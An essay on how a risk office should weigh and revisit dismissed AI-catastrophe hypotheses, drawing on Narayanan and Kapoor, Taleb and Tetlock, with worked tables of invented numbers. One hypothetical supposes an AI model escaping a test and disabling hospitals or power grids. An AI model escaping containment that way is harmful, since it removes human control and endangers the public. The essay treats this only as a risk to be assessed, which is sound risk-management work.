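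Scientists can also calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

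That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, but a good record is little reason to trust it here, because scores hardly test very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It would take around 100 million questions to be 95% confident that the perfect forecaster would get the better log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

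These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. The 2022 tournament had only 172, so the conclusion is the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also penalizes underestimates heavily, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the upper end of their range.

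They conclude that restricting the release of AI models deprives people who would have benefited, so a government that does this owes those people a reason they could be expected to accept. An unexplained guess is not enough. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can still be useful.

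### Does the same objection apply to estimates near zero?

A forecaster who says "one in a million" has no better reference class, theory or testable record than one who says 10%. If such weak evidence makes the 10% estimate unusable, the lower estimate is unusable too. Without a trustworthy estimate, we don't know the probability, so we can't conclude that it is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof is unequal. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because people are using high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom. They would demand the same scrutiny of low estimates if people used those to justify restrictions. This is a strong reply if the question is whether to pass a restrictive law. We do not normally ask people to prove that an activity is safe before allowing it, and if we did, anyone could block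 an activity by telling a frightening story about it.

But the reply concerns who has to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small. A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the danger worse. The reader adds that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

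*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision. A government that allows companies to build more powerful AI is relying on some view of the danger, even if nobody has written it down. The people who would bear that danger could ask for a reason they can accept for allowing it.

Someone could still defend a low estimate by pointing to the lack of precedents, an argument that takes no forecasting skill. This argument works well for an alien invasion but less well for AI, because companies are openly trying to build the systems in question.

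Joe Carlsmith, who devised the six-step model of AI risk, defends numerical estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) much as Karger does, because they make productive disagreement easier than a phrase such as "significant risk" would. They remain useful for this purpose even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such guess should justify a law.

Because of this objection, a reviewer cannot close a hypothesis only by citing a low estimate, which is a common practice. The reviewer needs a reason that would still hold if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred. For example, there may be no available precaution that would help, or the office may already be taking the ones that would.

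### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks the probability of a disaster is the wrong thing to forecast because it leaves out how bad the disaster could be.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) discuss *fat-tailed* quantities, such as deaths from pandemics, where a few enormous events account for most of the total. The average of past events is a poor guide to such quantities because the next event could be larger than all the others together. They reject the advice to wait for better data during a pandemic, and compare the situation to that of passengers who doubt the pilot's skill and get off the plane while they still can. For threats to survival that can spread through a whole system, they want "evidence of no harm" before society accepts the risk. They accept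 that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit this demand to processes that multiply, as infections do.

The paper also calls the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such extremes a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They say the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and were never meant to assess extremes. Experts chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that their methods probably lose their power as events become rarer.

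But they argue that Taleb needs probabilities too. Anyone who prepares for some disasters and ignores others has judged, at least tacitly, which ones are too improbable to prepare for. Without that judgment, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Preparing for disasters is expensive, so governments have to set priorities.

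Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer with a formula. Let *K* be a threshold, such as a million deaths, and let *P* be the probability of exceeding it. If we count only the events above the threshold, the expected number of deaths is

*K* × *P* + an extra amount for how far events go beyond *K*

Tournaments test forecasts of *P*, but with fat tails the extra amount can be far larger than *K* × *P*. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that there is a 1% chance of an event that kills more than a million people. Then *K* × *P* is 10,000 deaths. The total depends on how quickly larger disasters become less likely (up to a maximum of 8 billion deaths):

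| Each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 32 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| About 3 | 1.8 million |

The forecast is equally accurate in all four rows, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 100. Taleb is right that a government could not use the 1% forecast alone to decide how much to spend.

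Taleb and colleagues also doubt that better probabilities help anyone. They ask what a military planner would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. The planner would probably do nothing differently, but that is a very small revision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A revision of that size could well have justified buying masks and ventilators.

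Taleb's preferred methods estimate the shape of the tail from past extremes. Historians can supply centuries of data on wars and epidemics, but there is no such record for AI, so a forecaster would have to guess both the shape of the tail and the probability. Tetlock's methods have not been shown to work at such low probabilities either.

Forecasters can partly meet Taleb's objection by estimating the probability of losses of several sizes. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller AI disasters as well as the death of 10% of humanity, and Harford notes that its automated forecasts start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. Such estimates give a rough idea of how probability changes with the size of the loss. An office can then use the probabilities to decide which hypotheses to examine, and the possible losses to decide how much protection to buy.

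### Dividing 120 hours among three hypotheses

Suppose a national risk office has 120 hours this year to review dismissed hypotheses, and three candidates:

- **Test accident.** An AI model escapes from a test and disables hospitals or power grids. The office dismissed this because companies cut their test systems off from the internet.
- **Novice epidemic.** AI enables someone without training to start a major epidemic by 2028. The office dismissed this because laboratory work is difficult.
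- **Extinction by 2030.** AI kills everyone by the end of 2030. The office dismissed this as far too soon.

For each one, the staff estimate the chance that a review would at least double or halve the probability, and the chance that such a change would alter a decision. They also estimate how many lives the better decision would save on average. All the numbers are invented:

| | Test accident | Novice epidemic | Extinction by 2030 |
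|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Chance that the estimate changes | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that this changes a decision | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that the review changes a decision | 20% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Lives saved by the better decision | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Expected lives saved by the review | 10 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Expected lives saved per hour | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The office should review the first two, which take exactly 120 hours. The Hugging Face incident undermined the office's reason for dismissing the test accident, so that review is the most likely to change a decision. The epidemic review is less likely to change a decision, but would save more lives if it did.

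The office should leave the hypothesis of human extinction by 2030 dismissed, even though its estimate for extinction is more likely to change than its estimate for the epidemic. The office already keeps a record for the death of 10% of humanity by 2030, and nearly every precaution against that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Raising the extinction estimate from one in a million to one in 10,000 would therefore hardly ever lead the office to do anything new.

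The value of a review depends on how much the resulting decision would reduce the danger, not on the size of the catastrophe, even when 8 billion lives are at stake. For the extinction review to be worth as much per hour as the epidemic review, the better decision it leads to would have to save 10,000 lives on average instead of 400. A colleague who believes it would save that many should be able to say what the decision is.

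The office should write down what would lead it to reconsider a dismissed hypothesis. For example, the estimate of extinction risk would start to matter if someone proposed a precaution that helps only against extinction, such as a permanently staffed refuge.

The staff will not know these chances accurately before they start, so they can first spend an hour on each hypothesis, checking only whether the original reason for dismissing it still holds. They can then spend the remaining time on the hypotheses for which it doesn't.

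### Reopening too much and too little

Most of the hypotheses an office reopens will turn out to deserve their dismissal, even if it chooses well. Tetlock and colleagues estimate roughly how many false alarms superforecasters would have to accept in order to catch a given share of real events. Suppose an office has dismissed 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 deserve serious work, and its staff can tell them apart as well as superforecasters can on ordinary questions:

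| How readily the office reopens | Serious hypotheses reopened, out of 10 | Others reopened, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 5 | 158 |
| Readily | About 8 | 495 |
| Almost always | About 10 | 891 |

Even the reluctant office is right about only 3% of the hypotheses it reopens, and it misses half of the serious ones. Its staff would probably do worse than this, because these hypotheses are much harder to judge than tournament questions. The first look therefore has to take little work.

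An office should worry that it reopens dismissed hypotheses too often if it keeps reviewing the same one without new evidence, or if the only reason for another review is a headline or the size of the stakes. Estimates that rise after nearly every review are another warning, because people who expect a review to raise their estimate should have raised it already. A list of risks that only grows, while staff have less time for hazards such as floods and epidemics, is also a warning. A run of reviews that find nothing does not prove that the office reopens hypotheses too often.

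An office that reopens too few dismissed hypotheses may have an impressive record, because everything it reopens turns out to be serious, but usually this is because it waits until the danger is obvious. It should also worry if incidents keep happening in ways its threat models left out, if surprises keep pointing in the same direction, or if a rating stays the same after the reason for it has failed. The simplest test is to pick a dismissed hypothesis at random and ask the person responsible why the office dismissed it and what would reopen it. If nobody can answer, the office has forgotten the hypothesis and should spend an hour on it.
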